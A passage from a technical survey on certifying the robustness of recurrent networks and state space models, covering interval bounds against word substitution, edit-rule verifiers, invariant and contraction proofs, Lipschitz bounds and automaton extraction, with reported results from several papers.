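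$$\ell_{t,k} = \min_{w \in S_t} \phi(w)_k, \qquad u_{t,k} = \max_{w \in S_t} \phi(w)_k,$$

where $S_t$ is the set of words allowed at position $t$ and $\phi(w)$ is the vector for word $w$. In the one-neuron network $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t + h_{t-1})$, suppose the six values at every position lie between 0.2 and 0.5. After ten steps, the state must lie between 2 and 5, whichever of the 60 million sentences the attacker chooses.

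To bound the product of an LSTM gate and a candidate value, the verifier multiplies the ends of their intervals in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest results. If the gate lies between 0.2 and 0.8 and the candidate between −1 and 0.5, the four products are −0.2, 0.1, −0.8 and 0.4, so the interval for the product runs from −0.8 to 0.4.

A box around six words also contains many vectors that belong to no word. Jia and colleagues reduced this excess by training an extra layer that transforms each word vector before the verifier computes the box. Without that layer, their convolutional network never exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on development data.

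They tested the networks on 1,000 IMDB film reviews. The median review had $10^{31}$ allowed versions. A genetic algorithm searched for harmful substitutions.

| Network and training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| LSTM, with random substitutions added to the data | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| LSTM, certified | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| Convolutional, certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |

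After certified training, the LSTM's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy are less than two points apart. This means that the LSTM does worse than the convolutional network mostly because training made it less robust, rather than because its bounds are looser. Jia and colleagues suggest that bounds may loosen over the LSTM's long chain of steps, which would also make the training objective harder to optimise.

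They also checked whether certified training prevents an LSTM from remembering earlier words. The task was to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence matched, while the attacker could replace every word between them with any other. A 300-unit LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on sequences of 3 to 10 words, but it had to learn the task by ordinary training before certified training.

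Interval bounds also loosen as networks get deeper. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they became too loose to use on BERT, a deep language model without recurrence. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews.

Huang and colleagues limit how many words or characters the attacker may change. With at most three changes, the ten-word example has 16,176 possible sentences. Their verifier starts from the original and the 50 sentences with one change, and moves each of the 50 three times as far from the original. Any sentence with three changes is then the average of three of the moved points, so the convex hull of the original and the 50 moved points contains all 16,176 sentences.

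This helps a convolutional layer that reads several words at once. A recurrent network reads one word per step, and at a single position the stretched set is larger than the ordinary synonym box. Huang and colleagues left recurrent networks to future work.

### Insertions and deletions

Deleting a word moves every later word to a new position, so a box at each position no longer describes the attack. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) handles this with a method called ARC. The user writes each permitted edit as a rule that matches some words and replaces them with others, and sets how many times the attacker may apply it. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) introduced this way of describing edits for convolutional networks.

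If an attacker can delete "to" or "the" (but not both) from the text "to the movie" and can replace "movie" with "film" or "movies", there are nine possible texts, including the original. Many of them begin with the same words, so ARC stores the LSTM's state after each beginning and reuses it.

For deletions alone, let $N_j$ be the state after the first $j$ words with nothing deleted, and let $D_j$ be the set of states after the same words with one deletion. If the attacker may delete word $x_j$, then

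$$D_j = \{\mathrm{LSTM}(x_j, h) : h \in D_{j-1}\} \cup \{N_{j-1}\}.$$

Either the attacker deleted an earlier word and the LSTM reads $x_j$, or the attacker deletes $x_j$ and the state does not change. For "to the", $D_2$ contains the state after reading only "the" and the state after reading only "to". If the attacker may not delete $x_j$, as with "movie", the last term disappears.

These sets still grow with the text, so ARC replaces each one with the smallest box that contains it. If 100 words are deletable and the attacker may delete up to two, the attacker has 5,051 choices, but ARC keeps only three boxes per position, for zero, one and two deletions. The number of LSTM evaluations grows linearly with the length of the text. The boxes are less precise than the sets they replace. For example, joining the intervals from 1 to 2 and from 10 to 12 gives the interval from 1 to 12, which includes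 values that no permitted text produces.

ARC also provides the upper bound used in certified training. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni report that the resulting networks resist combinations of edits better than networks trained with earlier methods. ARC also works for LSTMs that read text in both directions or follow a sentence's grammatical tree.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) instead defines the set by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements.

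### How well the sets match real attacks

A set of permitted words can include replacements a reader would reject. For example, Jia and colleagues' genetic attack replaced "bad" with "wicked" and "badly written" with "desperately written". Requiring the same label for all such texts may force the network to ignore real differences in meaning. Merging every chain of neighbours into one word would be worse, since it would make 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary identical, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

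The synonym sets also omit ordinary rewordings, such as paraphrases that reorder a sentence. Huang and colleagues explicitly exclude paraphrases. ARC covers a rewording only if someone has written rules that produce it.

If the formal attacker cannot replace certain words, certified training can raise a network's certified accuracy by making it rely on them. Jia and colleagues therefore deleted every word outside the vocabulary for which they had defined neighbours. But 24,389 words in that vocabulary have no neighbours either, so the network could still rely on words that a real attacker can change but the formal one cannot.

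### State space models and longer contexts

In November 2026, Xie and Alanwar applied certified training against synonym substitution to small state space models, and found that training on short texts can hide a weakness on longer ones. In Mamba and in minGRU, a simplified GRU whose gates do not depend on the state, a channel whose state decays slowly also takes in little input at each step. If a channel's decay is $a$ and its bound converges to $Q$, the bound after $n$ tokens is $Q(1-a^n)$.

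The training reviews had at most 512 tokens. With $Q = 1$, a decay of 0.99 gives a bound of 0.99 after 512 tokens, and a decay of 0.9999 gives 0.05. Over an unlimited text, both bounds reach 1. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making a channel decay more slowly, without improving robustness on long texts.

Xie and Alanwar address this by computing part of the penalty for a context of any length and limiting how slowly channels may forget. With a limit of 512 tokens, minGRU networks averaged 83.7% clean accuracy on IMDB. For these networks, 75.0% of reviews could be certified on their own, and 72.2% when any number of copies of a context passage, with synonyms swapped throughout, preceded the review. Mamba did worse, and two of its three training runs fell below 78% clean accuracy.

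The limit on memory can also make networks forget earlier text. After 4,096 words of neutral text, the minGRU networks retained no detectable evidence of the review they had read. On a separate task that required memory, only a looser limit of 2,048 tokens preserved both the certificates and most of the memory.

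## Proofs whose cost does not grow with the sequence

The work of bound propagation grows with each step it covers, and its certificate holds only up to the last of them. That suits a short recording, but not a controller that runs all day or a model that reads text of any length. Two kinds of argument can cover many steps, or all of them, by analysing a single step. An invariant argument shows that any step starting inside a certain region of states also ends inside it, and a contraction bound shows that each step shrinks the difference between two runs. The behaviour of exact search on an unrolled network as the number of steps grows shows most clearly why these arguments are needed.

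### Exact search for an agent and its environment

An agent's actions change its environment, which then supplies the agent's next input. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) introduced RNSVerify, the first verifier for such agents when they run on a recurrent ReLU network. RNSVerify unrolls the network and describes both the network and the environment with linear constraints, using a binary variable for each ReLU. A mixed-integer solver then searches for a run that violates the property. The answer is exact if the environment is piecewise linear. Otherwise, it applies to a piecewise-linear approximation of the environment.

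They tested a 16-unit network that balances a pendulum by pushing it left or right with a fixed force. The pendulum starts upright or slightly to the right, and the property to verify is that after $n$ steps it leans no more than $\varepsilon$ to the left. For three steps and $\varepsilon = \pi/70$, or about 0.045 radians, the solver found a counterexample in which the pendulum starts upright and at rest, the network pushes it the same way every time, and it ends up 0.046 radians to the left.

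The agent's action at each step depends on everything it has observed so far, so RNSVerify adds a fresh unrolling for every step. Eight steps need $1+2+\dots+8 = 36$ copies of the recurrent layer. The number of constraints rose from 336 for one step to 13,881 for eight, or to 6,181 with a more efficient way of passing inputs through the unrolled network. With the more efficient version, every eight-step query took less than a second. However, solving time depends heavily on whether a counterexample exists. At three steps, a query took 6.1 seconds for $\varepsilon = \pi/50$ and 0.1 seconds for $\pi/70$, where one exists.

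Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023, *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*) removed the duplicate copies by defining the possible states at each step from those at the step before. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025, *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*) then added bound propagation, which shows that some ReLUs are always on or always off, so the solver has fewer cases to check. They compared all three methods on a simulated lunar lander whose controller has two recurrent layers of 32 units. The table gives the seconds needed to decide whether the lander's tilt stays below $\pi/30$ after a given number of steps.

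| Steps | Akintunde and colleagues | Hosseini and Lomuscio | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | Under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 8 | Over 10,000 | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | Over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

The improvements made it possible to verify about five more steps. At ten steps, the newest method is roughly four times as fast as its predecessor, less than the order-of-magnitude speedup the paper reports for longer horizons. Its running time still rises steeply with the number of steps.

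### Treating the memory as an input

Jacoby and colleagues avoid copying the network at all. Their program, RnnVerify, cuts the loop and treats the stored state as an ordinary input $m$. It also adds an input $t$ for the step number. The result is a feedforward network with one more neuron than the original, and the proof has three parts:

1. Propose a bound on $m$ that depends on $t$.
2. Check that the bound holds at the first step and that one step of the network preserves it.
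3. Check the property, letting $m$ take any value within the bound.

Take the earlier query, whether the one-neuron network $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t + h_{t-1})$ can reach 16 within five steps when its inputs lie between −3 and 3, and propose the bound $m \le 3(t-1)$. At the first step the stored state is 0, as the bound requires. If the bound holds at step $t$, the new state is at most

$$3 + 3(t-1) = 3t,$$

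which is the bound for step $t+1$. The bound is therefore an invariant. At the fifth step it limits the stored state to 12, so the new state is at most 15 and cannot reach 16.

RnnVerify finds the slope by binary search. A slope of 2 is too low, because an input of 3 at the first step already pushes the stored value above the bound. A slope of 4 gives the true but loose bound that left this query undecided in the earlier example. Any slope of at least 3 and less than 3.25 completes the proof.

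Layers with several neurons are harder because each neuron's bound depends on the bounds of the others. Suppose a neuron adds its own stored value and its neighbour's to an input of at most 3, and the proposed slopes are 8 for the neuron and 0 for the neighbour. The neuron's bound holds, since $3 + 8(t-1) \le 8t$. But if the neighbour needs a slope of 2, the sum can reach $3 + 10(t-1)$, which exceeds $8t$ from the fourth step onward. RnnVerify therefore uses a mixed-integer solver to choose all the slopes in a layer together. That calculation does include every step up to the chosen horizon, but it covers only one layer at a time and was never the bottleneck in the tests.

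Jacoby and colleagues tested the method on networks that recognise speakers. On a small network, RnnVerify answered a 180-step query in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours. They then ran 2,850 queries on six networks of about 220 neurons each, most of them in layers without memory. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the queries (67%) in a median time of 5.4 seconds per query and left the rest undecided. The table shows how many of 25 inputs RnnVerify could certify for each network.

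| Neurons with memory | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 + 2 in two layers | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 + 2 in two layers | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 + 4 in two layers | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The running time depends far less on the number of steps than it does with unrolling, but it still grew on some networks. With four memory neurons in one layer, the average rose from 0.6 seconds at 2 steps to 264 seconds at 20. The success rate also fell, and with one layer of eight memory neurons the method certified only 2 of the 25 inputs from the fourth step onward. The queries were also easier than those real speech would pose, because each input was one vector of 40 features repeated at every step, and each proof ruled out only the runner-up among 20 speakers.

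Jacoby and colleagues attribute the failures at longer horizons to the linear bound, which keeps rising with $t$ while the values in a trained network usually level off. In the network $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$ with inputs up to 3, for example, the state never exceeds 6. The best bound of the form $\alpha(t-1)$ on the previous state has a slope of 3, which allows a state of 31.5 at step 20. The method permits more flexible bounds, which would help, but most feedforward verifiers accept only linear constraints. Jacoby and colleagues implemented the method only for ReLU networks and left LSTMs and GRUs to future work.

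### Invariants with no time limit

The constant bound $h \le 6$ is an invariant of that network because $0.5 \times 6 + 3 = 6$, so it holds at every step. Hosseini and Lomuscio's unbounded method looks for proofs of this kind that an agent's environment always stays in a set $C$, the only type of property it covers. It works backward through the network's layers to find sets of hidden values that the recurrent layers never leave. From these it computes every action the agent might take while the environment is in $C$. If no such action can move the environment out of $C$ in one step, an environment that starts in $C$ never leaves.

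A positive verdict covers runs of any length and every response that the environment's rules allow, such as different gusts of wind. A negative verdict does not show that the agent will fail. Suppose the position of a cart changes by $s' = 0.5s + a$ and the agent always pushes back toward the centre with $a = -0.6s$. The next position is $-0.1s$, so a cart that starts between −1 and 1 stays there. The check as published combines every position in $C$ with every possible action, so it includes a cart at 1 pushed outward by 0.6, which ends at 1.1, outside $C$. The paper is a short abstract with a brief soundness argument and no experiments.

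Hosseini and colleagues extended the approach in 2025 to properties in linear temporal logic, which can express "always", "eventually" and combinations of the two. No algorithm can decide all such properties, so their procedures may return "unknown". For "always" properties they run two searches at once. One starts from the initial states and adds every state that can follow, until nothing new appears. The other starts from all conceivable states and applies the system's step repeatedly. This leaves a shrinking set that contains every state the system can be in after that many steps or more.

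The network $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$, with inputs of at most 3, shows why it helps to combine a search from the initial state with one from a wider range of states. Starting from 0, the largest possible state is 3 after one step, 4.5 after two and 5.25 after three. It keeps rising, so a search that runs until it finds no new states never finishes. Starting from any state between 0 and 100, the largest possible state after five steps is about 8.9. Since the first five steps from 0 stay below 6, this proves that the state never exceeds 10.

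Hosseini and colleagues applied this to agents that balance a pole on a moving cart. The pole had to stay within a given angle of vertical, and the cart within 1 unit of the centre, forever. A policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units satisfied this property, and each proof took less than 12 seconds. A policy with a single layer of 16 units failed at every angle tested. With a single layer of 32 units, the program found an invariant at the tightest angle in 41 seconds but ran out of time at two looser ones. The proof at the tightest angle also covers the looser ones, so the timeouts were a limitation of the search, not the policy. The environment's equations contain sines and cosines, which the researchers replaced with piecewise-linear approximations. The proofs carry over to the original equations only if someone also accounts for the approximation error.

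To refute an "eventually" property, the program looks for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal and so can repeat forever. This works only with exact encodings, because two over-approximated sets may overlap even when no real run repeats a state.

Checking a proposed invariant can be as hard as finding one when the controller and the environment are both complicated. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) splits the check into parts that separate tools can handle, and reports that checks that used to take hours or time out now finish in seconds. The user still has to supply the candidate invariant.

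### A decision task from neuroscience

To model decision-making, neuroscientists train recurrent networks on the same tasks they give human and animal subjects. In one task, the subject watches dots drift across a screen and then reports whether they moved mostly left or right. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues (2020) verified a ReLU network with seven state neurons that performs this task over 110 steps. The network waits for 10 steps, receives noisy evidence for 50 and holds its answer for 50.

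The method tracks the reachable states exactly as a collection of polytopes, which are regions with flat faces. A ReLU that can be on or off splits a polytope in two, so the collection can grow exponentially. To stop the growth, the program tries to enlarge a polytope until one step of the network maps it into itself, making it an invariant. If the invariant is also safe, no later step needs checking. It would hold however long a phase of the task lasted, because the limits on the input stay the same throughout each phase.

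The main property was that the network chooses correctly whenever all the evidence points one way and lies within a given range of strengths. The table shows how many of 30 ranges each method settled within 100 minutes. NNV is a general-purpose verifier that represents the same regions differently.

| Ranges | Polytopes alone | Polytopes with invariants | NNV, exact | NNV, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
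| Easy (19) | 19 | 19 | 16 | 19 |
| Hard, positive evidence (8) | 4 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Hard, negative evidence (3) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Invariants settled the hard positive ranges, where the number of polytopes grows very quickly. On the negative ranges, each polytope had too many faces, about 100,000 within 15 steps, but NNV's representation handled them in half a second. A second property was that one strong contrary signal does not overturn the rest of the evidence. The invariant method settled 23 of the 48 cases for this property, and exact NNV settled 29.

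The networks were unusually suitable for this because Zhang, Shinn and colleagues had trained them to be easy to verify. Seven neurons is close to the limit for exact polytopes.

### How far a disturbance can build up

A contraction bound needs no search for a region. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the clean and the altered hidden state after step $t$. Suppose each step multiplies an existing difference by at most $c$, and a change of size $e$ to the current frame adds at most $be$. If both runs start from the same state, then

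$$d_t \le c\,d_{t-1} + be \quad\text{and hence}\quad d_t \le be\,(1 + c + \dots + c^{t-1}).$$

If $c$ is below 1, the sum never exceeds $be/(1-c)$. With $c = 0.8$, $b = 1$ and $e = 0.05$, an attacker who alters every frame can move the state by at most 0.25, however long the sequence is. With $c = 1.2$ and the same $b$ and $e$, the sum reaches about 9.3 after 20 steps. That bound gives no information about a single tanh neuron, because its state always lies between −1 and 1.

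Turning the bound into a certificate takes one multiplication. If an attacker can move the state by at most 0.25, and moving it by 1 changes the right class's lead over any rival by at most 2, the attacker can reduce that lead by at most 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Every sequence with a lead above 0.5 is certified, and checking a sequence only requires running the network on it.

The weights give a simple value for $c$. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so a vanilla RNN shrinks differences if its recurrent matrix $W_h$ has a spectral norm below 1, meaning that it shortens every vector. This condition is stricter than necessary. For example, in a network of two neurons, one can store the tanh of the current input and the other the tanh of twice the first neuron's previous value. The recurrent matrix then doubles the length of some vectors, but no trace of an input remains after two further steps.

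The usual definition of contraction allows for such cases. As *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) states it, a network contracts with rate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 if any two runs that receive the same inputs satisfy

$$\|h_t^a - h_t^b\| \le \tau\,\alpha^t\,\|h_0^a - h_0^b\|$$

for some constant $\tau > 0$. The constant lets the difference grow at first, as long as it eventually dies away at the stated rate.

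### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

If a function has Lipschitz constant $L$, moving its input by a distance $d$ moves its output by at most $Ld$. Multiplying the norms of a network's matrices gives a valid constant, but usually a loose one, because the directions that different steps magnify most rarely line up. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, get tighter constants by convex optimisation over all the steps together.

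Their method, RNN-SDP, uses only the fact that the slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1. For two inputs to a neuron that differ by $\Delta v$, the outputs differ by some $\Delta y$ with

$$\Delta y\,(\Delta v - \Delta y) \ge 0.$$

Suppose we want to show that $\Delta y^2 \le \rho\,\Delta v^2$. Adding twice the quantity above, which is never negative, to $\Delta y^2 - \rho\,\Delta v^2$ gives

$$-(\Delta y - \Delta v)^2 + (1-\rho)\,\Delta v^2.$$

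If $\rho = 1$, this is never positive, so the original expression is not positive either, and $L = \sqrt{\rho} = 1$ is a valid constant. A whole network has one such inequality per neuron and step, each with its own nonnegative weight. Finding the weights that allow the smallest $\rho$ is a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices, so a solver can find the global optimum efficiently.

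Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained 100 networks to predict the water levels in a simulated three-tank system. They used a training penalty to keep the spectral norm of $W_h$ below 1, because otherwise the constant might grow without limit as the sequence lengthened. They then compared the computed constant with the largest magnification that a gradient-based search could find. The two differed by less than 1% for one-step sequences, but the computed constant was about 30% higher for long sequences of up to 100 steps. Random sampling did much worse than the search. Even with ten million pairs of inputs, it underestimated the largest magnification, especially for longer sequences, and so made the networks look safer than they were.

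The constants were highest for short sequences and levelled off after about ten steps, because the input in this calculation includes the initial state, whose influence fades. This matters for controllers that restart their model so often that it never gets past the sensitive early steps. Limiting the inputs to the range from −1 to 1 lowered the computed constant by only 1.1% on average.

RNN-SDP unrolls the network, so its computation grows with the sequence length, and each solution covers only the last output for one particular length. Its Lipschitz constant also bounds the output shift using the combined Euclidean length of the changes to all frames, which makes the bound weak against an attacker who can alter every frame. Changes of 0.05 to each frame have a combined length of 0.5 over 100 frames and 5 over 10,000. In a linear one-neuron network with $c = 0.8$ and $b = 1$, the best Lipschitz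 constant for long sequences is about 1.67. The resulting bounds on the output shift are 0.83 for 100 frames and 8.3 for 10,000, although summing the effects of the changes over the steps shows that the shift cannot exceed 0.25 in either case.

### Networks that contract by construction

Hamelbeck and Schiffer had to penalise large norms and check the result. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN), a design introduced in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021), contracts whatever values training gives its parameters. It connects a linear system to a fixed nonlinear function:

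$$
\begin{aligned}
h_{t+1} &= A h_t + B_1 w_t + B_2 x_t\\
w_t &= \sigma(C_1 h_t + D_{11} w_t + D_{12} x_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma$ is any suitable activation function, and the output is a linear function of $h_t$, $w_t$ and $x_t$. Since $w_t$ appears on both sides of the second line, the network must solve for it at every step, and the solution is the equilibrium in the name. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2025) notes that this inner equation includes ordinary multilayer, residual and convolutional networks as special cases.

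A matrix inequality on the weights guarantees both that the network is contracting and that its inner equation has a solution. Enforcing this inequality during training would normally require a constrained optimiser. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) describes how to compute the weights from free parameters instead, using a formula whose result always satisfies the inequality. In a network with a single recurrent weight $w$, one could set $w = 0.99\tanh\theta$ and train $\theta$. Every value of $\theta$ gives a weight between −0.99 and 0.99, so the network stays contracting under ordinary gradient descent. A similar formula enforces a chosen Lipschitz bound.

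Even with the restriction, RENs can represent every stable linear system and every deep feedforward network, and can approximate any contracting system with a Lipschitz bound, according to *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025). The guarantee includes an allowance for runs that start from different states, but does not fix the size of that allowance, and Hamelbeck and Schiffer consider RENs less suitable for models that restart often.

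### Contracting networks whose bounds diverge

A network can contract while a verifier's bounds on it grow, because the relaxation error that Lin and Hong describe builds up separately. The shape of the bounds can cause the same problem even in a linear network, where there is nothing to relax. In an example from Xie and Alanwar, each step turns a two-coordinate state by 45 degrees and shrinks its length by a factor of 0.85. Changes of $\varepsilon$ to every input can move the state by at most about $4.7\varepsilon$. But an upright box must be larger than the turned box it contains, and here each step multiplies the box's width by 1.2. After 20 steps the box extends about $93\varepsilon$ in each direction. A disk doesn't change shape when it turns, so disk-shaped bounds converge.

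The difference is just as large in trained networks. Some state space models use complex-valued decays, which turn the state in this way. In two such models, the box bounds became too large for the computer's number format on almost every film review preceded by 1,024 or more words. With disks, the two models kept certificates for 89% and 93.5% of reviews in the limit of an endless context, but only for tiny changes to the word vectors ($\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$).

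Another option is to train the network in a way that limits how much the boxes widen. *Bounded Reachability &amp; Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) trains a classifier for toxic text with a penalty on the largest row sum of absolute values in its recurrent matrix. That sum, which is 1.2 in the turning example, limits how much one step can widen a box. The share of inputs certified for changes of $10^{-4}$ stayed nearly flat from 8 to 64 steps with the penalty, but fell to zero by step 32 without it.

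Mamba needs no such penalty, because its decays are positive and each channel's update does not use the other channels' states. Suppose a channel's decay lies between 0.8 and 0.9 and its injection between 0.9 and 1.1. A state between 4.5 and 11 then stays in that range forever, since $0.8 \times 4.5 + 0.9 = 4.5$ and $0.9 \times 11 + 1.1 = 11$. Xie and Alanwar compute such ranges for a passage of context that repeats endlessly, where each copy may be altered differently, and then propagate the ranges through the layers. This takes a fixed number of passes over the passage, however often it repeats.

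But a real run starts at 0, and its state may still be below 4.5 after a short context. A certificate for every number of repetitions has to include those early states, which makes certification much harder. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, ordinarily trained networks kept certificates for 84 to 93.5% of reviews in the limit of endless repetition, but for at most 0.5% when the certificate had to cover every number of repetitions. The certified training described earlier closes most of this gap, but only when the context is predictable. For Mamba networks trained this way, an average of 85.5% of reviews were certified when the context was one neutral word repeated any number of times, but none were when it could be any text made from a set of eight words.

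### What contraction costs in memory

If every step shrinks the difference between two runs, it also shrinks the difference between having read a word and not having read it. With $c = 0.8$, about 1% of a difference is left after 20 steps. The objection is that a network with a strong guarantee has to forget. In the simplest case, memory and the effect of a disturbance grow by the same factor. Memory lasts for roughly $1/(1-c)$ steps, and a sustained disturbance can build up to $1/(1-c)$ times its size per step. Raising $c$ from 0.8 to 0.99 extends the memory from about 5 steps to 100, but it also raises the bound on the accumulated effect of a disturbance of 0.05 per step from 0.25 to 5.

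Xie and Alanwar prove a version of this for text that follows a document. If the following text is long enough, the network's answer no longer depends on the document, so no certificate can cover every length of following text for both possible labels. The minGRU networks that lost all trace of a review after 4,096 neutral words did so because of how they were trained, since two of three networks trained without the limit or the penalty for unlimited contexts still kept a trace.

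How much this forgetting matters depends on the task and on who wrote the early text. A controller for water tanks has little use for readings from an hour ago. In a language model, forgetting removes text that an attacker planted long before the question, but it also removes the user's early instructions. If the designer knows how far back the network must remember, they can set the rate of forgetting to match. In Xie and Alanwar's memory task, the limit that worked was 2,048 tokens, twice the span the network had to remember. Networks trained with that limit scored within five points of networks trained without it.

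Information about an input can also survive after the state forgets it. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* constructs contracting networks whose inverses are also contracting, so one can recover the inputs from the full sequence of outputs. This helps when a system uses every output, but not when it classifies a text from the final state alone.

A proof for unlimited time does not require contraction. Consider one neuron with $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$ and suppose that no disturbance exceeds 0.4 in magnitude. If the state is at least 0.8, the next state is at least $\tanh(1.6 - 0.4) \approx 0.83$, so the state stays above 0.8 forever. By symmetry, a state below −0.8 stays below −0.8. The neuron can therefore store one bit for any length of time, and a large enough input can still change it. The neuron is not contracting, because two runs with the same inputs can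 stay apart indefinitely, but these two invariant ranges prove that no sequence of disturbances within the bound can flip the stored bit.

The network that judges moving dots probably works in a similar way. Throughout the response phase it receives the same input whichever way the dots moved, yet it has to hold one of two answers for the last ten of 50 steps. A strongly contracting network would merge the two answers. The invariants that Zhang, Shinn and colleagues computed could certify a network that keeps them separate, but finding those invariants required searching for a region in seven dimensions, and nobody has shown that the search works for an ordinary LSTM with hundreds of neurons.

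## Automata learned from the network, and random sampling

A verifier can ignore a network's weights and run the network on chosen inputs to build a finite automaton that gives the same answers. The verifier then analyses the automaton instead of searching the network's state space for an invariant. This works for any architecture, as long as the inputs are words over a finite alphabet and the network accepts or rejects each word.

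### Learning an automaton from queries

The standard method for learning an automaton from a network is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It relies on two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a particular word, which takes one run of the network. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every word. If it doesn't, the query must return a word on which the two differ.

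*On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) gives an example over the letters a and b. The target accepts only the empty word, ab, abab and so on. L* keeps a table with a row for each beginning of a word and a column for each ending. An entry is 1 if the target accepts the beginning followed by the ending. L* treats beginnings with identical rows as leading to the same state.

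At first the only ending is the empty one. The row for the empty word is 1 and the row for a is 0, which gives an automaton with one accepting and one rejecting state. Both letters lead from the accepting state to the rejecting one, and b leads back. This automaton wrongly accepts bb, so an equivalence query can return bb as a counterexample. The beginnings a and b had looked identical, but adding another b makes the target accept one and reject the other. L* therefore adds b as a second ending:

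| Beginning | Followed by nothing | Followed by b | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty word | 1 | 0 | Start |
| a | 0 | 1 | Waiting for b |
| b | 0 | 0 | Dead end |
| aa | 0 | 0 | Dead end |
| ab | 1 | 0 | Start |

The table now has three different rows, and the three-state automaton built from them is correct. If a correct automaton exists and every query gets a correct answer, L* always finds the smallest one.

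The equivalence query is hard to answer for a recurrent network because no algorithm can decide in general whether a network and an automaton agree. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, approximate the answer by dividing the hidden-state space into regions and treating each region as a state of a second automaton. If this automaton and the one L* proposes disagree about a word, running the network on that word shows which is wrong. L* receives the word as a counterexample if its own automaton is wrong. Otherwise, the program splits a region that was too coarse.

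This search found words that some GRUs and LSTMs misclassified despite scoring 100% on their training and test data. However, Weiss and colleagues point out that the two automata can agree and still differ from the network. They also set limits on time and size because the automaton grew past 30,000 states for some networks. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies query-based extraction to transformers, where equivalence queries are as much of an obstacle.

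### Why a check of the automaton can mislead

Suppose a network must never accept a word containing aa. The three-state automaton above satisfies this, because aa leads to a dead end. But a network could accept the same words as the automaton plus one 40-letter word containing aa. If no query included that word, L* would produce the same automaton. An exact check would correctly show that the automaton meets the requirement, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network does too.

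The opposite error is also possible. The two-state automaton accepts aab, which breaks the rule, although the target rejects it.

*Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Yovine and Visca, 2021) reports such false alarms for a network trained on the action sequences of a cruise controller. The rule allowed a brake action only if the car had accelerated since the previous one. Seven extraction runs produced an automaton before the time limit, and five of these automata accepted sequences that broke the rule. The network rejected every such sequence that the model checker found. The researchers also generated two million sequences for each of the five automata, and found no rule-breaking sequence that both the automaton and the network accepted. All seven automata had exceeded the limit on their number of states, so they were rough approximations.

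### Judging altered strings with an automaton

*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses an automaton to decide whether an altered string should keep its label. A small change can alter a string's correct label, which rarely happens with images. For example, if valid strings must not contain 000, changing 00100 to 00000 makes the string invalid, so a correct network should change its answer.

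To measure how much room this leaves an attacker, they find each string's edit distance to the nearest string of the same length with the opposite label. They then average the distances over valid and invalid strings, giving both groups equal weight. Suppose only strings of all 1s are valid and the length is 14. The valid string is one edit from an invalid one, and invalid strings have seven 0s to replace on average, so the overall average is 4. If valid strings must instead have an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, the average is 1.

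One method extracts automata by clustering a network's hidden states and recording the most frequent transitions between clusters. For one type of network, whose update multiplies the state by the input, an average of 75% of the extracted automata classified every test string correctly, with a range of 50% to 100% across seven artificial languages called the Tomita grammars.

In the main robustness test, however, Wang and colleagues used the true automata. They took strings of 200 symbols that the network classified correctly and looked for a single edit that changed the network's answer without changing the correct answer. They tested five types of network on three of the grammars. In almost all cases, the networks withstood the attack on 96% to 100% of strings, but a vanilla RNN did so on only 4% of valid strings in one grammar. The networks had been trained on short strings, and the researchers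 attribute this failure to poor generalisation to long ones.

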